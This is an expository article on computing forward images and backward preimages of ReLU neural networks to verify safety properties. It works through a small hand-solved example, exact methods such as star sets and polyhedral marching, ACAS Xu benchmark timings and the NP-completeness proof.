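# Forward and backward reachable sets of neural networks: computing images and preimages to check safety properties

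## Images, preimages and what each can prove about safety

A neural network is a function with learned parameters that maps one list of numbers to another. Engineers use such networks to steer vehicles, advise pilots on avoiding collisions and label what a camera sees, and in each role some outputs are dangerous. Reachability analysis is the study of which inputs lead to which outputs. The forward reachable set, or image, consists of every output that the network can give on a stated set of inputs. The backward reachable set, or preimage, consists of every input that leads to a stated set of outputs. Engineers can use either set, or a good enough approximation of it, to determine whether any input in an infinite set leads to a dangerous output.

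People want such proofs because they now use learned components in systems such as robots. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) lists the familiar weaknesses of learned robot controllers: they are hard to interpret, they behave poorly in conditions unlike those of their training, and adversarial inputs can make them fail. Engineers can look for failures by running the system on many scenarios, which the field calls falsification, but finding none does not prove that the system is safe on untested inputs.

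### Networks, input sets and unsafe sets

Much of the literature on reachability concerns feedforward networks with ReLU activations. Each layer of such a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and then, except usually in the last layer, applies an activation function to every entry of the result. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is on when its ReLU receives a positive number and off otherwise. Multiplying by the weights and adding the biases is an affine map (a linear map plus a constant), and ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so the whole network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into linear regions, and the network is a single affine map on each region.

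The input and output sets are usually polytopes. A polytope is a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. The simplest kind is a box, which has a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. A polyhedron is defined the same way but may be unbounded.

Let f be the network, X the set of inputs to check and U the set of unsafe outputs. The safety property is that no input in X gives an output in U. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) defines verification as showing that x ∈ X implies f(x) ∈ Y, where Y is the set of permitted outputs, so U is everything outside Y. For an image classifier, X might be every picture within a small distance of a given photograph, and U every output in which some wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. This U is a union of half-spaces, one for each wrong label, and a verifier can check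 them one at a time.

Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, identify the forward reachable set with the image in the ordinary mathematical sense,

f(X) = {f(x) : x ∈ X},

and the backward reachable set with the preimage. For most purposes the preimage also needs a stated domain D, a region that contains X and every other input of interest:

f⁻¹(U) = {x ∈ D : f(x) ∈ U}.

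Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, call this the restricted preimage. If D were the whole input space, the set would generally be unbounded. Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, point out that this happens even when the output set is a single point. For example, a single ReLU outputs 0 for every z ≤ 0, so the preimage of 0 is unbounded. Restricting the inputs to D can also exclude physically unrealistic states, which the output set alone does not rule out. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, give the example of a vehicle. If the analysis allows speeds that the vehicle would never have, the set of positions from which it could reach the target becomes very large.

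### A network small enough to solve by hand

A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output makes the definitions concrete. Its domain is the square D = [−1, 1]², and X is the whole square unless a smaller set is named. The network computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y = h1 + h2,

and the unsafe set is U = {y ≥ 1.5}.

For any two numbers a and b, max(0, a) + max(0, b) is the largest of 0, a, b and a + b. The output y is therefore the largest of 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2x1. None of these exceeds 2 on the square, and 2x1 equals 2 along the edge x1 = 1. At (−1, 0) the output is 0. The network is continuous, so its output takes every value in between, and the image f(X) is the interval [0, 2], which includes unsafe outputs.

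The preimage is the set of inputs whose output is at least 1.5, which happens exactly when at least one of 2x1, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 is at least 1.5. The condition 2x1 ≥ 1.5 gives a strip along the right-hand side of the square, from x1 = 0.75 to x1 = 1, with area 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The condition x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 adds a small triangle to the left of the strip, with corners (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1) and (0.75, 0.75) and area 0.03125. The condition x1 − x2 ≥ 1.5 adds the triangle's mirror image at the bottom of the square. The preimage therefore has area 0.5625 out of 4, about 14 percent of the domain.

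This set is not convex. A convex set contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, but (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) both give y = 1.5, while their midpoint (0.5, 0) gives only y = 1. No single convex polytope can therefore equal the preimage, and any convex set that encloses it must also include harmless inputs such as (0.5, 0). With a slightly smaller domain that stops at x1 = 0.7, the strip disappears and the preimage splits into two separate triangles. Larger networks behave the same way on a larger scale. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) describes true preimages as frequently non-convex and highly disjointed.

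### One safety statement in two directions

The network is safe on X if its image misses the unsafe set, f(X) ∩ U = ∅. It is also safe on X if the preimage of the unsafe set misses X, f⁻¹(U) ∩ X = ∅. These are the same statement. If some output lies in both f(X) and U, then an input x ∈ X produced it, and that x belongs to the preimage of U. Conversely, an input that lies in both X and the preimage has an output that lies in both f(X) and U. Forets and Schilling list the general identity behind this,

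f(X) ∩ U = f(X ∩ f⁻¹(U)),

and since the image of a set is empty only when the set itself is empty, one intersection vanishes exactly when the other does.

With exact sets, forward and backward analysis always give the same verdict. The direction still affects how much computation is needed and how much of one result can be reused for the next question. When the sets are approximate, as they nearly always are for networks of realistic size, the direction can also change the verdict. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method needs exponential time in the worst case. That result concerns a yes-or-no question, and describing the entire preimage is a larger task, which *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) calls AllDNN-Verification. *Enumeration-Guided Training of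 Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes this task as #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, rather than just deciding whether one exists.

### What an approximation proves

An over-approximation (or outer approximation) is a computed set guaranteed to contain the true set, and an under-approximation (or inner approximation) is one guaranteed to lie inside it.

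| What one computes | Check | If the check succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation of the image f(X) | It is disjoint from U | Safety | No verdict: the overlap may contain no real output |
| Real outputs f(x) for chosen x in X | At least one lies in U | A violation, at that x | No verdict: other inputs remain |
| Over-approximation of the preimage of U | It is disjoint from X | Safety | No verdict: the overlap may contain only harmless inputs |
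| Under-approximation of the preimage of U | It contains a point of X | A violation, at every such point | No verdict: it may have left out unsafe inputs |

The example network shows each of these outcomes. Suppose the first input never exceeds 0.4, so the input set is [−1, 0.4] × [−1, 1]. The network is safe on this set, where its largest output is 1.4, at (0.4, 1). A quick bound that treats the two neurons separately gives at most 1.4 for each, and therefore y ≤ 2.8. The interval [0, 2.8] contains the image but overlaps U, so it does not establish whether the network is safe. It includes outputs above 1.4 because the bound allows both neurons to take their largest values at once, which no single input makes them do.

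The backward check succeeds on the same question with an equally crude set. The box [0.5, 1] × [−1, 1] contains the preimage of U but no input whose first coordinate is at most 0.4, which proves safety. But the box has area 1, much larger than the preimage's 0.5625, and it gives a false alarm for the input set [0.5, 0.7] × [−0.5, 0.5]. That set lies inside the box, yet no output on it exceeds 1.4.

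The strip x1 ≥ 0.75 is an under-approximation. ReLU(z) is never less than z, so y is at least (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1, which is at least 1.5 everywhere in the strip. Any input set that overlaps the strip therefore contains a violation. Avoiding the strip does not prove an input set safe, because the input (0.6, 0.95) lies to the left of it and gives y = 1.55. Rober and colleagues do not use under-approximations to certify safety because such a set may miss states that lead to the target.

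Testing has the same weakness in the forward direction. In the example, the unsafe inputs in the input set [−1, 0.55] × [−1, 1] form two triangles with a total area of 0.0025, while the whole set has an area of 3.1. A thousand independent, uniformly random tests would all miss the triangles about 45 percent of the time.

Over- and under-approximations are most informative together. Albool and Shoukry compute both for the same preimage, which divides the domain into inputs certain to reach the output set, inputs certain not to, and inputs that are still undecided. In the example, the strip (area 0.5) is certainly unsafe, the region outside the box (area 3) is certainly safe, and the band between x1 = 0.5 and x1 = 0.75 (area 0.5) is undecided.

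So far, the output set has been one to avoid. When it is a goal, an under-approximation of its preimage is useful because it contains only inputs that are certain to reach the goal. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) verify controllers that must reach a goal and avoid a hazard, so they compute both over- and under-approximations of backward sets. If a set contains only inputs that are certain to give safe outputs, the rest of the domain is an over-approximation of the preimage of U.

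### Soundness and completeness

A method is sound if it never gives a wrong verdict, and complete if it always reaches a verdict. A tool that answers only when one of the checks in the table succeeds, and otherwise returns "unknown", is sound however loose its approximations are. It need not be complete, and looser approximations make it return "unknown" more often.

Liu and colleagues define soundness and completeness slightly differently, which matters when reading claims about particular tools. In their survey, a solver is sound if the property holds whenever the solver returns "holds". It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and the property fails whenever it returns "violated". By these definitions, a tool that reports a violation as soon as its enclosure of the image touches U is sound but incomplete. Under the stricter definition above, it is unsound because some of the violations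 it reports do not exist. They list termination, which means finishing after a finite number of steps, as a separate property. Every method in their survey is sound and terminating in their sense, and several give up completeness for speed.

Tools can regain completeness by splitting the input domain, or by separating a neuron's on and off cases, and analysing each part separately. The approximations are usually tighter on smaller parts, but the number of parts can grow exponentially, as expected for an NP-complete problem.

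The same pattern appeared earlier in the analysis of ordinary programs. *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* (Ascari, Bruni and colleagues, 2023) classifies program logics by direction, forward or backward, and by kind of approximation, over or under. Hoare logic, the classical system for proving programs correct, over-approximates the final states a program can reach. The logic of necessary conditions over-approximates the starting states that can lead to a given result. Ascari and colleagues prove that a statement in either logic is valid exactly when the corresponding statement about the complementary sets is valid in the other. This result generalizes the equivalence of the two safety statements.

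They find no such equivalence between the under-approximating logics. Incorrectness logic, which runs forward, guarantees that certain errors occur but does not identify the starting states responsible. For example, a program might end in the error z = 42 whenever x is even and y is odd. From the starting condition z = 11, the forward logic can prove that the error is reachable, although starting with z = 11, x = 0 and y = 0 leads to no error. Sufficient incorrectness logic, which runs backward, yields the condition "x is even and y is odd", and every start that meets it fails. A programmer fixing a bug would prefer the second result. An engineer with an unsafe network has much the same problem, because the image [0, 2] of the example network proves that unsafe outputs exist but does not show which inputs cause them.

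### Why going backward does not undo going forward

Most networks can't be run in reverse to find a preimage, because several inputs share one output. Rober and colleagues attribute this to ReLU, which sends every negative number to zero, and to weight matrices, which may be singular and so send different vectors to the same result.

The example shows both effects. In a quarter of the square, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), both neurons are off and the output is 0. Along the edge x1 = 1, the neurons take different values at each point, 1 + x2 and 1 − x2, but the output, their sum, is always 2. So if X is the single point (1, 0), its image is the number 2, and the preimage of that number is the whole edge. In general, X is contained in f⁻¹(f(X)), and equality is guaranteed only when f is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. An analyst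 who encloses the image of X and then computes the preimage of that enclosure should therefore expect a set larger than X.

Some networks do have inverses. Vincent and Schwager were surprised to find that a variety of ReLU networks that had not been trained to be invertible are homeomorphisms, continuous one-to-one maps whose inverses are also continuous. One was the closed-loop model of a system that taxis an aircraft along a runway using camera images. However, a homeomorphism must have as many outputs as inputs, which rules out the example network and most classifiers.

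The lack of an inverse is also a practical problem for methods that carry sets back through the layers. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) describes how these sets quickly grow to infinity once they pass back through a ReLU, and its method avoids the problem by using forward bounds for the backward analysis.

### Fixing the inputs or fixing the hazard

Once an engineer has computed an enclosure of the image f(X), they can compare it with any number of unsafe sets, and checking a new one takes almost no extra computation. If X changes, they have to compute a new enclosure. In a backward computation, one enclosure of the preimage f⁻¹(U) can be used for every input set within the domain, but it has to be recomputed if the unsafe set U changes. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* therefore bases the choice between the two on which set is known in advance and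 how often each one changes. However, the exact method of Vincent and Schwager can find the preimages of several output sets in a single pass, with some added computation for each.

The backward result is also more useful after a failure, because it consists of the dangerous inputs. In the example, these inputs all have large values of x1, and holding x1 below 0.5 excludes them. The size of the set also shows what proportion of inputs are dangerous. Zhang and colleagues consider requirements such as "at least 90 percent of these inputs give a permitted output", and note that an approximation of the image cannot establish them. In the example, unsafe values fill a quarter of the interval [0, 2], but this fraction does not determine the proportion of inputs that produce them, which is 14 percent.

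When reachable sets are approximated, forward and backward methods can give different answers even to the basic question of whether a system is safe. Rober and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that passes above or below an obstacle, depending on where it starts. A forward method that keeps one convex set for each time step must cover both routes with a single shape, which also covers the obstacle, so the proof fails. The backward sets enclose the states that lead to a collision, and because they do not touch the robot's starting region, the robot is safe. The forward proof fails because it uses a single convex shape, so a forward method that followed the two routes separately might well succeed.

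The example network also has inputs for which a forward method proves safety and some backward methods cannot. When each coordinate is within 0.05 of (0.5, 0), each neuron is at most 0.6, so y ≤ 1.2 and even the crude forward bound is enough. A backward method that encloses the preimage in a single convex set fails here, however tight the set, because (0.5, 0) lies halfway between two unsafe inputs and any such set must contain it.

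## Exact computation, one linear region at a time

The preimage in the example is a union of three adjacent convex polygons, though it is not itself convex. More generally, for any ReLU network, if the domain is a polytope and a finite list of linear inequalities defines the output set, then the preimage within the domain and the image of the domain are both finite unions of polytopes. Exact methods compute these unions one linear region at a time, which is possible because the network is a single affine map on each region.

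### From an activation pattern to a polytope and an affine map

An activation pattern is the record of which hidden neurons are on and which are off for a given input. For a fixed pattern, nothing nonlinear remains in the network, because applying the ReLUs amounts to multiplying by a diagonal matrix Λ, with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. With one hidden layer, weight matrices W1 and W2, and bias vectors b1 and b2, the output is

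y = W2 Λ (W1 x + b1) + b2 = Cx + d, where C = W2 Λ W1 and d = W2 Λ b1 + b2.

A deeper network has one such matrix Λ for each hidden layer, and C becomes a longer product of the same form.

The pattern also determines where this map applies. Each first-layer neuron receives an affine function of x. Once the first-layer pattern is fixed, so does each second-layer neuron, and so on through the network. A neuron is on where its function is positive and off elsewhere, so each neuron contributes one linear inequality, and the inputs that satisfy all of them form a polytope within the domain. Vincent and Schwager note that the boundary can belong to either side, because a neuron that receives exactly zero outputs zero whether it counts as on or off.

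In the example, W1 has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), W2 is (1, 1) and there are no biases. If the first neuron is on and the second is off, Λ sets the second row of W1 to zero, so C = (1, 1) and y = x1 + x2. This map holds where x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0, which is the triangle at the top of the square.

### Both directions on one region

Suppose that the inequalities Gx ≤ g describe a region, that y = Cx + d holds on it and that the output set is {y : Ay ≤ b}. Finding the preimage takes only substitution. Putting Cx + d in place of y gives A(Cx + d) ≤ b, so the inputs in question are

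{x : ACx ≤ b − Ad and Gx ≤ g}.

This is already a polytope in the usual form, at the cost of two matrix multiplications.

The image is just as easy to write if C has an inverse. Then x = C⁻¹(y − d), and the region's inequalities Gx ≤ g become GC⁻¹y ≤ g + GC⁻¹d. But C has no inverse when the network has fewer outputs than inputs, and often has none when it has equally many, because neurons that are off delete rows. The image is then a projection, obtained by taking all pairs (x, y) that satisfy y = Cx + d and Gx ≤ g and eliminating x. The classical procedure, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, removes one variable at a time by combining every lower bound on it with every upper bound, which can greatly increase the number of inequalities. With a single output, as in the example, the image is an interval, and two linear programs (optimisations of a linear function under linear constraints) find its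 ends.

On a single region, then, computing the preimage is easier than computing the image. We can check safety there without the image by solving one linear program to determine whether the polytope of unsafe inputs displayed above contains a point.

The example network has four regions, each a triangle of area 1 with one corner at the origin:

| Neurons 1 and 2 | Other two corners | Output y | Image | Inputs with y ≥ 1.5 | Their area |
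|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | (1, 1), (1, −1) | 2x1 | [0, 2] | x1 ≥ 0.75 | 0.4375 |
| on, off | (1, 1), (−1, 1) | x1 + x2 | [0, 2] | x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 | 0.0625 |
| off, on | (1, −1), (−1, −1) | x1 − x2 | [0, 2] | x1 − x2 ≥ 1.5 | 0.0625 |
| off, off | (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | {0} | none | 0 |

The union of the four images is [0, 2]. The three pieces of the preimage have a total area of 0.5625, as before, and meet only along the diagonals of the square. These calculations are easy, but for larger networks the number of regions makes the problem difficult, and exact methods differ mainly in how they visit those regions.

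### Splitting sets layer by layer

One way to compute the reachable set exactly is to push the input set forward through the network and split it whenever a neuron can be either on or off. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, do this one layer at a time. They apply the layer's affine map to each polytope, split the result according to the signs of its coordinates and set the negative coordinates to zero. A layer with n neurons has 2ⁿ sign patterns, so each polytope that enters it can be split into as many as 2ⁿ polytopes, all of which go on to the next layer.

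The number of polytopes is typically far below the worst case. Xiang and his co-authors tested a random network with three inputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons each, for which the bound is 2⁴⁹, more than 500 trillion polytopes. The image of the cube [−1, 1]³ consisted of 1,250. Most sign patterns never occur. Seven neurons have 128 possible sign patterns, but seven planes can divide three-dimensional space into at most 64 parts, and the first layer produced only 20. The computation still took about 21 minutes on a laptop, or 12 with four cores in parallel.

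In *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Tran, Musau and colleagues cut the set one neuron at a time instead. They first bound each neuron's input and skip the cut if the input can't be negative. When a cut is necessary, they leave the positive part unchanged and project the negative part onto the plane where that coordinate is zero. If the projected part lies inside the positive part, they delete it.

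In the example, the first affine map turns the square into a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The cut for the first neuron keeps the right half and flattens the left half onto the vertical segment from (0, −2) to (0, 2). That segment is already an edge of the right half, so it can be deleted as a separate piece. The cut for the second neuron keeps the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and flattens the rest onto one of the triangle's edges, so only the triangle remains. The sum of its coordinates runs from 0 to 2, which is the correct image. The deletions save work, but the triangle alone doesn't show all the inputs that produce these outputs. For example, one of the deleted segments included the hidden values of the unsafe input (0.6, 0.95).

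How a polytope is stored also affects the amount of computation needed. Inequalities make it easy to cut a polytope with a plane, while a list of corners makes it easy to apply an affine map. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, point out that earlier polytope methods kept converting between the two forms, and that converting in either direction takes a lot of computation.

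Star sets avoid the conversion. A star set consists of a centre c, generators v1, …, vm, and linear constraints on the coefficients that multiply the generators:

{c + α1v1 + … + αmvm : Pα ≤ q}.

Applying an affine map to the set means applying it to the centre and multiplying each generator by the weight matrix, while the constraints stay the same. Cutting the set with a half-space adds one row to Pα ≤ q and leaves the centre and generators unchanged. When a neuron is off, its entry is set to zero in the centre and in every generator. *NNV* (2020), which describes a verification tool of the same name, attributes the speed of its exact algorithm to how little computation affine maps and half-space cuts take. Linear programs are still needed to determine whether a neuron can change sign within the set.

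If the coefficients of the starting star are the inputs themselves, they remain so throughout the computation. In the example, the final star for the case where both neurons are on has centre 0, generators 2 and 0, and the constraints α1 + α2 ≥ 0 and α1 − α2 ≥ 0, along with the limits of the square. The constraints describe the linear region, and the centre and generators give the map y = 2x1. Adding the constraint 2α1 ≥ 1.5 gives the corresponding piece of the preimage, so a forward computation with stars can also return the inputs that cause a violation.

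Yang and co-workers keep the same link to the inputs but store each polytope as a face lattice, which lists its corners, edges and higher-dimensional faces and records which faces contain which. An affine map moves the corners and leaves the rest of the record unchanged. A neuron's plane cuts a polytope if there are corners on both sides of the plane, which can be checked without a linear program. Each face that the plane crosses yields a new face one dimension lower.

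### Marching from region to region

The other way to visit the regions is to finish one before starting the next. Vincent and Schwager's Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM) algorithm begins at any point inside a region. It runs the network at that point to get the activation pattern, then uses the pattern to compute C, d and the region's inequalities.

Most of these inequalities are redundant, because other neurons already impose tighter limits. To test an inequality aᵀx ≤ β, the algorithm removes it and maximises aᵀx under the rest. If the maximum is at most β, the inequality is redundant. Otherwise it is essential and defines a face of the polytope, with another region on the other side unless the face lies on the edge of the domain. In the worst case this takes one linear program per constraint, but a quick bounding-box check first removes up to 90 percent of the redundant ones.

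The algorithm then crosses each face into the neighbouring region. Flipping only the neuron whose inequality defines the face may not be enough, because a change in an early layer can affect later neurons. Some neurons receive exactly zero throughout a region, for example because everything that feeds them is off, and they may receive something else on the other side. Vincent and Schwager therefore recompute, layer by layer, the state of every neuron whose input is zero on the shared face. All other neurons keep their state, because their inputs are strictly positive or strictly negative at points inside the face and, since the network is continuous, can't change sign at the crossing. The new pattern gives the new region, and the process repeats until no unvisited neighbour is left. The search finds every region because a chain of neighbours connects any two.

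In the example, the search starts at (0.5, 0), where both neurons are on. The essential constraints of this region are x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and the domain limit x1 ≤ 1. The limits on x2 are redundant because x2 lies between −x1 and x1. Crossing x1 = x2 turns the second neuron off and leads to the top triangle, while crossing x1 = −x2 turns the first off and leads to the bottom one. The left triangle borders both. If the search only needs to determine whether the square contains an unsafe input, it can stop in the first region, because 2x1 ≥ 1.5 has a solution there.

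This is why RPM can stop early. Each region it finishes comes with the complete map from input to output, so a linear program can test it for unsafe inputs immediately. A method that takes the whole set through one layer at a time has no outputs to test until it reaches the last layer. RPM also needs less memory, since it can move finished regions to disk and keep only their activation patterns. But early stopping comes from the order of the search, so a splitting method could also do it by carrying one piece through to the output before returning to the others.

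### Timings on the ACAS Xu networks

The usual test for exact methods is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) describes the decision logic of the ACAS X family as a large numeric table. Researchers trained neural networks to replace the table because the networks need much less memory.

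There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and a range of times until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 hidden neurons in six layers. The five inputs are the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for five advisories, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) lists the advisories as "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns of 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns of 3 degrees per second.

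Guy Katz and his colleagues published ten safety properties for these networks together with Reluplex, a solver that extends the simplex method of linear programming to ReLUs. Under Property 3, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The input set is a box. The unsafe set contains the outputs whose "clear of conflict" score is no higher than any of the other four, so four linear inequalities describe it.

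Tran's group verified property 3 on three of the networks by computing the whole image. Each image consisted of 107 to 345 polytopes and took 17 to 77 minutes to compute on a four-core machine. Checking the images against the unsafe set then took less than three seconds, so checking other properties over the same inputs would take almost no extra time. Later methods are much faster. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), exact star sets were on average over 70 times faster than the polytope method on ACAS Xu and almost 19 times faster than Reluplex, and face lattices were faster still.

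Vincent and Schwager used their backward algorithm to check property 3 on four networks, and compared it with face lattices, Reluplex and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Each program ran on a single core, and the times are in seconds:

| Network | Verdict | RPM | Face lattices | Reluplex | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1,7 | unsafe | 0.01 | 6.66 | 2.15 | 0.70 |
| N1,8 | unsafe | 0.01 | 5.45 | 4.32 | 1.49 |
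| N3,8 | safe | 19.72 | 9.35 | 231.28 | 40.13 |
| N5,6 | safe | 31.92 | 17.28 | 366.39 | 54.07 |

RPM was more than 500 times faster than face lattices on the unsafe networks, but on the safe ones it had to visit every region and took about twice as long as face lattices. Four networks and one property are a small sample. A time of 0.01 seconds also suggests the search reached an unsafe region almost immediately, and the speedup would be smaller if unsafe inputs were rare and far from the starting point.

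Exact methods do not always finish, even on this benchmark. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) reports that exact analysis of one ACAS Xu property timed out on three networks, though it gave correct verdicts whenever it finished. The over-approximate analysis in the same experiments verified only some of the networks.

### Repeated steps and invertible networks

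When a network predicts a system's next state from its current one, running it T times is the same as running T copies joined end to end as one network. RPM can analyse this longer network directly. In their first paper on the method, Vincent and Schwager trained a network with 12 hidden neurons to imitate a damped pendulum and joined 50 copies, for a total of 600 neurons. For starting angles of up to 90 degrees and angular speeds of up to 90 degrees per second, the long network had 2,781 regions, and computing the image took 87 seconds on a laptop.

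They also computed the backward set, meaning the states in this range from which the pendulum nearly comes to rest at the bottom after 50 steps, with its angle within 5 degrees of zero and its speed within 2 degrees per second. All of these states had positive starting angles. A real pendulum behaves the same way on both sides, so the backward set exposed an error in the learned model.

The search can be shorter when the network is a homeomorphism, the kind of invertible network mentioned earlier, because the preimage of a connected set is then also connected. After finding one region that meets the preimage, the search only needs to continue through neighbours of regions that meet it.

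Vincent and Schwager test for this property with a known condition on the matrices C. For each size r, they take the determinant of the first r rows and columns of C in every region. The network is a homeomorphism if, for every r, these determinants are nonzero and have the same sign in all regions. With one input and one output, this means that all the slopes have the same sign, so the function always rises or always falls. The test requires a full list of the regions, but only for one copy of the network, because composing homeomorphisms gives another homeomorphism. For a learned model of the van der Pol oscillator, a standard example of nonlinear dynamics, one copy had 248 regions and ten copies had 33,946. With the shortcut, the search through the ten-copy network visited 2,735 regions and took one minute instead of 16.

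Their largest example is the runway-taxiing system. Its state is the aircraft's distance from the centreline, up to 5 metres to either side, and its heading error, up to 15 degrees. One network approximates the picture that a wing camera would take in a given state, another computes the rudder angle from the picture, and a third predicts the state a fifth of a second later. Together they form one ReLU network with two inputs and 93,298 regions, which RPM took 44 hours to list. Vincent and Schwager estimate that this system is about a hundred times the size of the piecewise affine systems in earlier work of this kind.

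The list showed that the system has three fixed points, two of them stable. They took a small polytope of states around each stable point, all guaranteed to converge to it, and then computed preimages step by step to find more states that lead there. After 51 steps, or about ten seconds of taxiing, they had 13,805 polytopes in which every state converges to one of the two stable points. The proof covers the three networks together, including the one that imitates the camera, so it applies to a real aircraft only as far as the imitation is accurate.

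RPM can also supply the list of regions to other software. A learned model of a motor-driven pendulum had 217 regions, and a standard control toolbox used them to compute the set of states from which the motor can keep the pendulum within set limits indefinitely. This set consists of 958 polytopes in three separate parts, and took ten hours to compute.

### Exact preimages from the output backward

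One can also compute an exact preimage by starting from the output set and undoing one layer at a time. Forets and Schilling trace this method to work by Frédéric Maire in 1999, when networks mostly used smooth activation functions and the method was generally approximate. They adapt it to ReLU networks, where it is exact. Undoing an affine map uses the substitution described earlier. To undo a ReLU layer, one takes each on-off pattern in turn and keeps the points with that pattern that the ReLUs map into the target set.

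In the example, the condition y ≥ 1.5 becomes h1 + h2 ≥ 1.5. Let u and v be the inputs to the two neurons. If both are positive, the condition is u + v ≥ 1.5. If only u is positive, it is u ≥ 1.5, and if only v is positive, it is v ≥ 1.5. If neither is positive, the output is 0, so no point qualifies. Substituting u = x1 + x2 and v = x1 − x2 gives the same three pieces as before, except that they extend to infinity and must still be cut off at the edge of the square.

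A drawback of working backward is that the algorithm considers on-off patterns in the later layers before determining whether any input can produce them. In experiments with many neurons per layer, Forets and Schilling found that most of the resulting sets were empty. The number of sets can grow exponentially with the total number of neurons, as it can when working forward.

An exact preimage can reveal how a network behaves on inputs that testers would be unlikely to try. Forets and Schilling trained a small network to imitate the parabola x²/20 for x between −20 and 20, then computed which inputs give outputs between 100 and 105. For the true parabola, these inputs lie between 44.72 and 45.83 and between −45.83 and −44.72. For the network, they lie between 68.46 and 71.48 and between −80.88 and −77.35. The network's output also rises on both sides, but less steeply than the parabola and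 not symmetrically. The preimage of the negative numbers was empty, which proved that the network never outputs a negative number.

Kyle Matoba and François Fleuret computed exact preimages in 2020 for VCAS, a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its nine networks each have one hidden layer of 21 neurons. Zhang and colleagues later used the same input region, in which the relative altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate and the time remaining vary while the intruder's climb rate is fixed. Even for these small networks, the exact preimage of one advisory consists of 131 polytopes on average, according to *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023). The paper's approximate method needs 12 and is several hundred times faster. In *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2022), Nancy, Maillet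 and Barbier instead solve each layer's equations symbolically. They too conclude that exponential running time rules out large networks.

### Why exact computation does not scale

A network with N hidden neurons has 2ᴺ conceivable activation patterns, but most cannot occur because they impose contradictory conditions on the input. Vincent and Schwager cite Nⁿ, where n is the number of inputs, as a better estimate of how many do occur. For an ACAS Xu network, this gives about 2 trillion patterns over the whole input space, compared with about 10⁹⁰ conceivable ones. A safety property usually concerns only a small part of that space, where they report 100,000 to a million regions for networks with a few hundred neurons. They know of no accurate way to predict the number without listing the regions.

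Because of the exponent in this estimate, exact methods do well on control systems with two to five inputs and badly on images. Tran and co-authors analysed networks that classify 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. When only seven pixels could vary, the exact method took about 4 minutes for a network with 141 neurons and 11 minutes for one with 250. With 1,000 neurons, it did not finish within the ten-minute limit set for that network.

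Deciding whether a network is safe doesn't require listing all the regions, but the problem is still NP-complete. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) finds and repairs gaps in the original proof by Katz and his colleagues, and also shows what makes the problem hard.

A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that one can check quickly. Here the question is whether some allowed input gives an unsafe output, and the evidence is an activation pattern, with one bit for each neuron. The network is affine on the region with a given pattern, so we can check whether that region contains an unsafe input by solving a linear program, which takes polynomial time. The original proof used the unsafe input itself as evidence, without showing that one can always write such an input with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange's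 argument implies that such an input always exists.

The other half of the proof shows that the question is at least as hard as 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the problem is to find truth values that satisfy all of them. Sälzer and Lange turn any such formula into a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The inputs can also take values in between, so the network has to detect these. For each variable x it computes

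ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½),

which is the distance of x from ½. It reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is exactly 0 or 1. With k variables, the sum of these terms is therefore k/2 if every input is a proper truth value and less otherwise.

The network then subtracts a penalty for each clause. The penalty for "A or not B or C" is ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c), which is 1 when A and C are false and B is true, and 0 for all other truth values. The output can therefore reach k/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. The network can output at least k/2 exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also solve 3SAT quickly.

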